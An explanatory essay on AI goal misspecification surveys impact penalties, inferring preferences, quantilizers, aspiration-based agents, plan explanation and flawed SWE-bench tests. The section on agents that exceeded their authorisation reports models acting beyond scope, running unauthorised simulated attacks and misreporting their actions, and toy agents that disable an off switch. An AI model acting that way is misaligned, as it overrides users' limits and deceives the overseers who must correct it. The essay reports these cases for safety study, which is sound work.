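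The loss depends mainly on the assumptions that resources are shared and that the objective has no limit. Breaking a vase saves the arm two moves, but the pieces are of no further use to it. In contrast, an agent can convert almost any amount of money, electricity, attention or time into progress on a task. The loss would disappear if the robot had to leave all unmentioned attributes at their starting values, and penalties for side effects are based on this idea.

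### Does a goal that can be met escape the theorem?

Once a state passes a success test, raising revenue further adds no reward, so the robot has no reason to take resources from anything else. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes an objective that keeps rising, so it doesn't apply to goal sets.

Goal sets are still not necessarily safe. If the goal is "revenue of at least 5", a balanced state with 5 for every attribute meets it, but so does a state with revenue 10 and 0 for everything else. The theorem no longer predicts the second state, but the goal still allows it.

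The level of the requirement also matters. If the goal requires revenue of 5, utility can still reach its maximum of 20. If it requires 9.9, the squares of the other three attributes can add up to only about 2, so utility can't exceed 12.3 in any state that meets the goal. Meeting a barely achievable goal uses up nearly all the resources, so it does almost as much damage as pursuing an objective without a limit.

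*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result that seems to cover success tests, because it allows many outcomes to have the same reward. The agent in this result knows its environment perfectly and picks the behaviour with the highest expected reward under the stated goal. If several behaviours tie, it picks the one whose results come first on a fixed list that is unrelated to what the designer wants.

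They compare the agent with two baselines. One is behaviour chosen without any knowledge, such as that of a humanoid robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. This is useless but harmless. The other is a highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal, which may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value to the designer falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ between these two baselines. To avoid catastrophe, the stated goal must contain at least this much information about what the designer wants:

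$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{q} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-q}\right].$$

Here $I$ is in bits, and $q$ is slightly above the average value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. For each outcome, one averages a capable agent's best chance of bringing it about over the environments the agent might face, and $p$ is the largest of these averages.

In their simplest version, $q$ can be the share of outcomes that are safe. If this is 1 in 1,000, $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $p$ is one in a million, the bracket is about 4 and the goal needs about 4 million bits. That is half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel, which a designer could supply. The requirement becomes impractical only when good outcomes are far rarer, as Marklund and colleagues argue they are. For an agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future record of its work, which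 might take terabytes to describe. Since any one record is unlikely to be attainable, the designer would need to specify millions or billions of alternatives.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. In the cup world, however, the single condition "vase whole" determines the value of 100 of the 200 states. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The result is therefore strong evidence against listing good outcomes one at a time, but weaker evidence against using rules, examples or language, which all rely on generalising from some outcomes to others.

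Marklund and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which such a pattern is missing. An electricity company asks a very capable agent to reduce outages. Most outages occur because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. The company could forbid this once it noticed, and Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually rule out any particular failure after identifying it. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to identify in advance.

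### The reward for being more certain

So far we have assumed that a state either passes the test or fails it. But a real agent is often unsure whether it has succeeded or whether the result will last. It then has to maximize the probability of success, which can nearly always be a little higher.

Suppose the user wants the cup on the table this evening, and the agent has three plans with these invented probabilities.

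| Plan | Chance of success | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cup down and stop | 99% | None |
| Put it down, then check it again | 99.9% | A short delay |
| Check it again, then lock the room | 99.99% | Nobody can use the room |

An agent that cares only about success will lock the room if that makes success more likely. With more power, it would find plans that are even more likely to succeed and have larger effects. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes this argument with a machine that must produce a million paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it can always gain from counting again and acquiring more resources to count with. On this view, a goal set limits what the agent has to achieve but not how much effort it puts in.

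The argument applies when the agent must rely on imperfect sensors, or when the goal must stay true after the agent reaches it. It does not apply to most of the experiments described so far, because in a simulator the agent can read the state exactly, and many attempts end as soon as the test passes.

A penalty for effort also weakens the incentive to take extra measures. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for failure and 1 point for each extra measure. A second check is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, which reduces the expected loss from failure by 9 points. Locking the room reduces it by only 0.9 points, so the agent leaves the room open. But this calculation includes only the penalties someone has specified, so it ignores the inconvenience to people who want to use the room, just as the vase was ignored.

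### A threshold for the probability

Another reply is to change what counts as success. The user could ask for a plan with at least a 99% chance of putting the cup on the table. All three plans meet this condition, and the agent gains nothing by raising the chance from 99% to 99.99%, so it has no incentive to keep trying endlessly.

However, it does not give the agent a reason to prefer the modest plan. Locking the room also has a chance of at least 99%, so the three plans are tied, and the agent must now choose among acceptable plans instead of acceptable states. It will put the cup down and leave if it examines simple plans first and stops at the first one that qualifies, but it may not if it examines them in another order. Stuart Armstrong has similarly argued that a *satisficer*, an agent that looks for a good enough result instead of the best one, might build a maximizer or turn itself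 into one, because a maximizer would probably meet the threshold too.

The number also has to suit the task. At 99.95%, only the plan that locks the room qualifies, so a user who picks a high number to be safe may exclude every ordinary way of doing the task.

The agent could also be unsure whether it has met the threshold and start checking again, depending on what the threshold refers to. If it refers to the agent's own estimate, the agent can look the number up. If it refers to how often such plans really succeed, the agent has to find out, and more investigation could always help.

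These arguments concern idealised agents that compare every possible plan. They show that a threshold removes one reason for extreme behaviour, but that something else has to make the agent behave moderately.

### When the next goal is out of reach

The choices a goal leaves open can also harm the agent's own task. For a long task, a planner often breaks the route into intermediate goals and passes them to the agent one at a time. If an intermediate goal is a set of states, the agent may run into the *chaining problem*, where it enters the set at a state from which it can't reach the next goal.

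In *A tale of two goals*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) used four simulated tasks to study the choices a goal leaves open. In one, a car moves along a corridor at constant speed and gets stuck if it hits a wall. Each goal specifies the car's position but not the direction it faces. A car given only its next goal may arrive facing the wrong way for the turn that follows. Similarly, a humanoid robot may reach the right spot with such a wide step that it loses its balance.

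Using complete states as goals avoids the problem, because the planner can choose states that fit together, but the agent then has to match every joint and speed again. Some systems keep the looser goals and have the planner adapt, for example by proposing only sequences the agent can already follow. Serris and colleagues point out that this can exclude routes a better-informed agent could take.

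Their remedy gives the agent its next two goals:

1. The policy takes as input the current state, the next goal and the goal after that.
2. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each goal it reaches. Reaching the first goal does not end the calculation of future reward, so the value of arriving there includes the prospects of reaching the second.
3. Hindsight relabelling picks two later states from the same attempt and uses the earlier one as the first goal and the later one as the second.

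The cup world shows why this changes the agent's choice. Suppose the first goal is "cup on the table" and the second is "cup at place 1, vase whole", with a discount factor of 0.9. The quick route breaks the vase, so it earns $0.9^4 = 0.66$ for the first goal and nothing for the second. The careful route earns $0.9^6 = 0.53$ for the first goal and $0.9^9 = 0.39$ for the second, or 0.92 in total. The agent therefore takes the quick route if it considers only the first goal, but the careful route if it considers both.

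The table gives the final success rates, averaged over 50 training runs. All the agents used the same basic learning algorithm.

| Task | Next goal only | Final goal only | Next two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a corridor | 20% | 86% | 100% |
| Ball in a maze | 98% | 2% | 100% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| Walking humanoid | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The agents behaved differently even when their success rates were equal or nearly equal. When given only the next goal, the ball entered turns too fast, bounced off the walls and took 510 steps to finish instead of 335. On the cart task, the agent given only the next goal learned in less than half as many steps, but it slowed down before every intermediate goal in case it had to stop there.

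Looking further ahead made the results worse, although in theory it should help. The humanoid's success rate fell to 18% when it prepared for three or four goals, and to 0% when it prepared for the whole route. In the car task, Serris and colleagues found signs that training did not reliably carry information back from distant goals. An earlier version, *A tale of two goals* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2025), used a different learning algorithm on navigation and balancing tasks, and also got better results with two goals than with one in most cases. In both versions, an expert planner supplied the goals, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with a planner that makes mistakes.

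The method protects an unmentioned variable only if one of the next two goals depends on it. If no later goal requires the vase to be intact, the agent still has no reason to go around it.

### Agents that exceeded their authorisation

Similar problems have appeared in AI agents that use software tools to carry out long tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about what it had done.

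An incomplete goal could explain some of this behaviour. If a user asks for finished software but doesn't specify which services the agent may use, software built with an unsafe service still meets the request. An incomplete goal doesn't explain the dishonesty as easily. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the testers had expressly forbidden the other actions.

Tests of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, show this more clearly. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it continued even though its instructions prohibited everything outside a given list. Sometimes it recognised in its reasoning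 that an action was out of scope but went ahead because it considered the action harmless or not explicitly forbidden.

In these cases, the model disregarded a stated limit. An incomplete goal does not explain this, since the instruction covered every possible target as either on the list or off limits. Incompleteness may have played a part earlier, if training rewarded finished tasks and seldom penalised actions outside the permitted scope, but the tests can't confirm this. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and it noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

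OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, the company observed failures that its existing tests had not covered, and paused access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added new tests, trained the model further, began monitoring whole attempts and gave users more control. OpenAI says the failures arose because a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

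Persistence also makes such a model useful. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than its predecessor but was worse at staying within its scope.

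## How can the remaining choice be settled safely?

An agent that ignores changes its goal doesn't mention can cause damage, such as breaking a vase in its way, but it will get little done if it avoids every such change. Researchers have proposed four ways to deal with this. The agent can infer what the user left unsaid, receive a penalty for changing the world, choose among acceptable plans without looking for the best one, or ask the user.

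### What an unbroken vase reveals

A robot usually starts work in a place where people already live. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) treat the condition of that place as evidence of what people want. Vases break easily, so one that has survived for years in a busy room suggests that someone has taken care of it.

Suppose a resident has carried cups past the vase five times. If she didn't mind breaking it, she would have taken the quick route half the time, and the vase would have survived all five trips with probability $0.5^5$, or about 3%. If she did mind, and avoided it 95% of the time, the probability would be about 77%. An intact vase is therefore about 25 times as likely if she minds. A robot that began with even odds would now be 96% sure that she does.

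Shah and colleagues' algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*, does this for whole histories. It assumes that the person acted for $k$ steps before the robot arrived and usually, but not always, chose good actions. For a reward function with weights $\theta$, the probability of finding the room in state $s_0$ is

$$p(s_0\mid\theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts}} p(s_{-k})\prod_{t=-k}^{-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t,\theta)\,T(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

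where the sum covers every sequence of states and actions that ends in $s_0$, $\pi$ is the person's policy under $\theta$, and $T$ gives the probability of each move's result. The algorithm looks for the weights that make $s_0$ most likely, allowing for how plausible they were beforehand. It then adds them to the reward the user stated, and the robot maximizes the sum.

In a small simulated room, a robot that had to reach a door walked around a vase that wasn't part of its stated reward. In another test, the stated reward was zero everywhere. The robot found two apples in a basket that had been empty when the person began, inferred that she wanted apples, and picked more.

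The method can only detect preferences that have visibly affected the environment. In Shah and colleagues' example room, walking on the carpet leaves no marks, so the state of the room reveals little about whether the person objects to it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a carpet that does show wear. If that carpet is still pristine although it lies on a convenient route, people must have avoided it, and the robot should too.

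In the most serious failure in the tests, the robot broke a vase far from the person's usual route. She had no reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. When the algorithm was not given her starting position and considered every possible one, some of the possible routes passed the vase, and the robot avoided it. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so an agent could not infer this wish from their past actions.

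These tests used tiny worlds, a complete model of how each world works, and features chosen by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the model and the hand-chosen features with learned networks. In simulations of moving bodies, its agent reproduced a particular skill from a single state of an expert performing it. The idea can therefore work in larger worlds, but copying a skill is different from discovering what a household wants to protect.

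### Reading a goal in the light of where someone wrote it

A stated goal can also be evidence of what its designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a designer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so it is reliable evidence of their wishes only in those situations. In their example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. She gave lava no penalty, but any penalty would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot can't infer from the missing penalty whether she wants it to avoid lava.

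If $\tilde w$ are the weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights she intended and $\tilde M$ the world she had in mind, the model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

Here $\xi$ is an attempt by a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, $\phi(\xi)$ counts features of the attempt, such as steps on grass, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. This means the designer probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the world she had in mind. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for every candidate $w^*$.

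Suppose the designer of the cup-carrying arm worked in a room without a vase. The data would then fit a weight of 0, −50 or even +10 for a broken vase. The agent samples several candidate weights and picks the plan with the highest worst-case score. The quick route breaks the vase and scores −4 plus the unknown weight, so its worst case is −54. The careful route scores −6 under every candidate, so the agent takes it.

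The worst case depends on what the designer scores as zero. If one option scores 0 under every candidate, the agent will choose it unless an alternative is better under all of them. Setting the starting state to zero therefore makes an uncertain agent stay where it is. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by setting the average features from the designer's own world to zero. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) notes that the agent can take the worst case separately in each state or once for the whole attempt. Taking it in each state is more cautious and worked better in the 2017 tests.

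In a simulated world that was 5% lava, the method reliably avoided the lava when the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain. It still helped when the robot received only 50 raw numbers for each square, but less so when the designer had defined the reward using a classifier that could recognize only the familiar terrains and could mistake lava for the target.

An agent that is cautious about everything new will also avoid good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their agent would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, the same false rejection that conservative concept boundaries produce. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) raise a more damaging objection in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Hadfield-Menell's method protects things the designer never encountered, but it assumes that the stated reward is right for the designer's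 own world. If that world contained a vase and she forgot about it, the agent will conclude that she doesn't mind it breaking.

### A price on closing off options

An *impact penalty* doesn't require the agent to guess anyone's wishes. It subtracts points for changes to the world, whatever they are. Krakovna and colleagues divide such a penalty into a *baseline*, the state with which the agent compares the present one, and a measure of the difference. The agent receives

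$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ is the difference and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, counts the options an action destroys. If $R(x;y)$ is the probability that the agent could eventually get from state $x$ to state $y$ if it tried, then

$$d(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}\max\left(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\right),$$

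where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. In the cup world, nobody can mend the vase. Breaking it puts 100 of the 200 states out of reach, so $d$ is 0.5. Carrying the cup around the vase costs nothing, because the arm can still carry it back. The quick route saves two points, so if the agent pays the penalty once, any $\beta$ above 4 makes it take the careful route.

A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the next. With two vases, relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both.

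However, the formula weights all states equally. If the arm could permanently scratch the underside of the table, doing so would also make half of the states unreachable and incur the same penalty as breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from people which states deserve more weight, but this would again require knowing what users want.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, compare abilities instead of states. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\ldots,R_N$, which the agent never pursues. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward it could still earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

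$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Suppose one auxiliary reward is for keeping the vase whole, another is for having the cup at place 1, and the agent could earn 10 points from each. Breaking the vase reduces what the agent could earn from the first to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The fraction is 10/20, so the agent loses $\lambda/2$.

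Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards in their experiments at random, so none was designed to protect vases or anything else in particular. Five such rewards were enough to make the agent avoid side effects in small grid worlds. Turner and colleagues explain that many goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one goal usually affects others too.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Disabling an off switch counts as a gain, because the agent can then earn more under almost any reward, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the version that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while a planning agent that penalised both left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues caution that penalising gains can also hinder useful changes.

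### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. Using the agent's starting state, the most obvious baseline, can penalize the agent for changes it did not cause and so give it a reason to prevent them. In one of Shah and colleagues' tests, a toy train ran along a track, and an agent penalized for differences from the starting state immediately broke the train, which kept it in place. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because the customer would otherwise have eaten it and changed the world irreversibly.

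Comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

The third option compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. But if it puts a vase on a belt and the vase falls off three steps later, the vase would have fallen even if the agent had done nothing at that step, so the comparison misses the damage. The penalty must therefore also compare how the world would develop after the action with how it would develop after doing nothing.

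| Baseline | Behaviour it can cause | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Stops other people and processes from changing things | Compare with inaction |
| Never having acted | Undoes its own good results | Compare one action at a time |
| Doing nothing this once | Ignores delayed damage | Predict what follows each choice |

Even the third baseline fails if doing nothing is disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so spilling the coffee on purpose earns no penalty. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but someone would have to define such a baseline for each task.

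### When the user wants the change

A penalty for changing the environment applies to broken eggs as well as broken vases. An agent that has to make an omelette should still break eggs, so the designer can choose a penalty weight large enough to protect the vase but small enough that the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs. This works only if the stated reward includes the purpose of the change, which here is making the omelette.

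Shah and colleagues tested a case in which avoiding impact apparently went against the person's wishes. A toy train needed a new battery every ten steps, and the person had already used one to keep it running. The robot's stated reward was only for reaching a door. Agents with either of two impact penalties treated using a battery as damage and let the train stop, while an agent that inferred the person's wishes from the state of the room delivered the battery. In a test with a faraway vase, the agents with penalties protected the vase, but the agent that relied on inference did not.

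The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose in advance. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, reaching the goal was worth 1 point and ended the attempt. Nothing is attainable after the attempt ends, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the agent earns $1-\lambda$ for finishing. When $\lambda$ was above 1, this reward was negative and the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, so that a poorly chosen weight is more likely to make the agent too cautious.

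*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises the original method because it has no principled way to set the weight and no guarantee about how often the agent will cause harm. The paper's new method adjusts the weight while the agent runs and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also allows other scores in place of the auxiliary values, which then don't need to be computed. Someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable, but they no longer have to guess how many points to deduct for them.

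### Choosing like a careful person, only somewhat better

Unlike the agents described so far, a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), does not look for the highest score. It starts from a *base distribution*, such as the ways people usually do the task. It ranks those ways by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how common each is.

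No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c].$$

If $q$ is 0.1 and the base behaviour causes a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 1,000. The designer doesn't have to know what the disaster would be. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor also shows that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

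Suppose that once in 200 trips, people carrying a cup take the quick route and break the vase. The quick route has the highest score, so an agent that maximizes its score takes it and breaks the vase every time. The quantilizer chooses from the top tenth, which includes the quick route, and takes it once in 20 trips. This is ten times the human rate, the most the bound allows.

With a success test, every success scores the same, so the agent can pick a successful human attempt at random and copy it. If people succeed 40% of the time, any kind of harm is at most 2.5 times as common as it is across all human attempts. But if people succeed once in a million attempts, the factor is a million and the bound is practically useless. A quantilizer is therefore safest on tasks that people can already do fairly well.

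Choosing at random does not by itself protect against bad goal states. An agent that picked at random among the states with the cup on the table would aim for one with a broken vase half the time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that visits every state and then settles in a random one whose observed reward is at least $\delta$. When $n$ of the $|\mathcal S|$ states display a false reward, the paper's bound on the loss is best at $\delta = 1-\sqrt{n/|\mathcal S|}$. If one state in 100 displays a false reward, this threshold is 0.9. The expected loss is small when few states display false rewards, but in the cup world half of the goal states are bad.

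Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If the agent quantilizes each of four successive choices with $q=0.1$, each choice can multiply the risk by up to 10. Together they can multiply it by up to 10,000, so the bound on a risk of 1 in 10,000 rises to 1. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Quantilizing once over complete plans would avoid the problem, but there are usually too many plans to examine.

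*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how anyone would choose $q$. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance but increase risk, possibly until the agent suddenly fails. The paper also argues that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. A related worry is that a quantilizer might hand its task to a maximizer. MIRI answers that it will avoid doing so if the base distribution treats such a step as bizarre.

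### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig and his co-authors in the SatisfIA project avoid maximizing in another way. The user gives the agent an *aspiration*, such as a number of apples to bring home, and the agent tries to meet it on average without exceeding it. In its simplest form the method works as follows:

1. Using a model of the world, the agent computes the lowest and highest totals it can expect from each state and after each action.
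2. It gives each action a target, the value in that action's range closest to its current target.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower, then chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the average correct.
4. When it sees the next state, it places its new target at the same relative position in that state's range.

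In an example from SatisfIA, the agent can walk to a market or take public transport, which gets it there in time only two times in three. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples, so on average it can get 3 to 6 apples by walking and 2 to 4 by public transport. Suppose the user wants 3 apples. If the agent walks, 3 is at the bottom of the range, so it buys one pack. If it takes public transport, 3 is in the middle of the range, so on arrival it aims for the middle of 3 to 6, which is 4.5, and tosses a coin between one pack and two.

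Both plans bring 3 apples on average, but the second brings 0, 3 or 6 with equal probability, which is almost certainly not what the user meant. In a more alarming example from SatisfIA, an agent has to restore the Earth's average temperature and does so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

The expected total is guaranteed to equal the target if the model predicts correctly and the target is feasible at the start. The proof also assumes a finite world in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. The target can be a range, so for a goal set, the user could ask for at least a 95% chance of ending in an acceptable state.

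*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to several quantities at once. For example, the user can ask for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. The totals the agent can achieve form a complicated shape, so the method approximates it with a simpler one whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. At each step, it then moves the user's target region and shrinks it where necessary to keep it achievable. Preparation time grows only in proportion to the number of possible moves and results.

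An aspiration usually leaves many policies open, and the SatisfIA project aims to use this freedom to make the agent safer. Simple rules for doing so have failed. In one example, an agent has to gather 14 apples in a week and can pick at most six a day. A rule meant to keep its targets moderate led it to pick the maximum on the first two days. Another rule, which discouraged large changes on any one day, led it to wait and then pick the maximum on the last two days. The project is therefore studying rules that look further ahead. It also recommends keeping some randomness, because any list of safety rules may leave something out. The vase is protected only if the aspiration or one of the safety rules covers it.

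### Asking before acting

A question can supply information that the agent could not infer, but the agent needs a reason to ask.

One reason to ask the user is that the answer might change what the agent does. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the user minds about the vase, in which case breaking it would lose 50 points. If a detour loses only 2 points, the agent should take it. Asking would save those 2 points in the 70% of cases where the user doesn't mind, or 1.4 on average, so the question isn't worth asking if it burdens the user by more than that. But suppose the only route breaks the vase, and failing to deliver the cup loses 20 points. Without asking, the agent expects to lose 15 points by going ahead and 20 by refusing. If it asks, it will refuse only in the 30% of cases where the user minds, so it expects to lose 6 points, which is 9 fewer than if it went ahead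 without asking.

The agent can use the other methods to find questions to ask the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking about the rewards their method leaves uncertain. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could report conflicts between the stated reward and the one it inferred, instead of adding the two rewards together. Krakovna and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhang and others, in which the agent may change certain features of the world and must ask about the rest.

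All these proposals require the agent to have a variable for the relevant feature. Asking too many questions also burdens the user, and answers given without reading the questions provide no protection.

### Showing the user a plan

Users also may not know what they want until they see what is possible. *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning* (Eifler, 2025) studies tasks in which the agent can't achieve all of the user's goals. The program shows a sample plan, the user asks why it leaves out a goal, and the program lists what they would have to give up to include it. The user then revises the goals and gets another plan.

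In her main example, researchers plan a day for a Mars rover with limited energy and memory and fixed periods for sending data. They want pictures and soil samples from several places. The first plan omits a picture of newly discovered ice. When they ask why, the program reports that the rover can't both photograph the ice and collect a soil sample from a certain rock.

The program finds such conflicts by looking for the smallest sets of goals that no plan can achieve together. If the picture and the soil sample are each possible alone but not together, they form one of these sets. Any larger set that contains both is impossible too, so the program doesn't need to report it. A user who insists on one of the two knows to drop the other.

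The researchers can also ask why the conflict exists. The program then relaxes the limits step by step until the conflict disappears. The rover can't deliver both items with 8 units of energy, but it can with 9 if the researchers give up several of the other pictures and samples. They can then decide whether a longer charging period is worth it.

Eifler tested the explanations with 100 crowdworkers in each of three types of task. People who had the explanations found better trade-offs than people who saw only the plans. This is good evidence that explanations help people choose among goals they have already listed. It is weaker evidence that they bring out unmentioned wishes, which come up only if the user notices something wrong in a plan. If a plan for the cup listed the gripper's moves but not the vase, the user would see nothing to object to.

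Eifler also explored learning a user's preference, as a temporal logic formula, from plans the user marks as good or bad. The tests used hidden formulas in place of real users, so they don't show how well people can judge the plans.

### What each approach has to know

The table compares the approaches by the information they require and by the cases in which they fail.

| Approach | What it needs | When the vase can still break | When it can block something useful |
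|---|---|---|---|
| Infer from the state of the world | A model of the world and of how people acted in it | Nobody had a reason to go near the vase | The inferred wish to keep things as they are outweighs the task |
| Infer from the stated reward | The situations the designer had in mind | The designer overlooked a vase in one of them | Something new would be beneficial |
| Penalise impact | A baseline, a measure of change and a weight | The weight is too low, or inaction would break it too | The user wants an irreversible change but didn't state it |
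| Quantilize | A trusted base distribution | People often break it, or $q$ is very small | Success requires something people hardly ever do |
| Aim for an aspiration | An accurate model and a feasible target | No target or safety rule covers it | The safety rules exclude useful actions |
| Ask or show a plan | A user with time and enough knowledge to answer | Neither the agent nor the user thinks of it | The user is unavailable or answers too slowly |

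Because the methods fail in different ways, designers could combine them. An agent could infer what it can from the room, penalize everything else, and ask when the penalty rules out every plan that meets the goal. In the battery test, such an agent would have had reason to ask about the train only if keeping it running had been part of its goal.

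## How can one tell whether the written set is the intended one?

An agent that chooses carefully among acceptable states will still fail its user if the success test accepts the wrong states. Any test, like a success classifier, can make two kinds of error. If the test accepts the set $X$ and the user intends the set $X^*$, false acceptances are the states in $X$ but not in $X^*$, and false rejections are the states in $X^*$ but not in $X$.

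In the cup world, suppose the user intends the 40 states in which the cup is on the table and the vase is whole. The table compares four tests of whether the written set matches the intended one.

| Test | States accepted | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Cup at place 2 or 3 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Cup at place 3, gripper at place 8, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 39 |
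| Cup on the table, vase whole | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Tightening a test removes states from $X$. This can eliminate false acceptances but not false rejections, and every good state it removes becomes a new false rejection. A user who worries about the edges of the table might replace the first test with the second, which removes 20 bad states and 20 good ones. The fourth test removes only bad states because its extra condition concerns exactly what the first test missed, but the user has to realise that the vase matters to write that condition.

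### Tests that reject correct programs

The best measurements of both errors come from software. SWE-bench is a collection of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model reads a description of a problem and writes a *patch*, a change to the code. Many different patches could solve the same problem, so automated tests stand in for the set of good ones. Some tests check that the patch fixes the problem, and others check that everything else still works. The developers who originally fixed the problem wrote these tests to check their own fix.

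In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it audited 138 of these, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked whatever they flagged. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, although its detailed breakdown also counts flaws in the problem descriptions.

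That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share could be higher because the audit left out 362 problems, but the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to those because o3 usually solved them.

In about 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In about 26, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. The developers of one project had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

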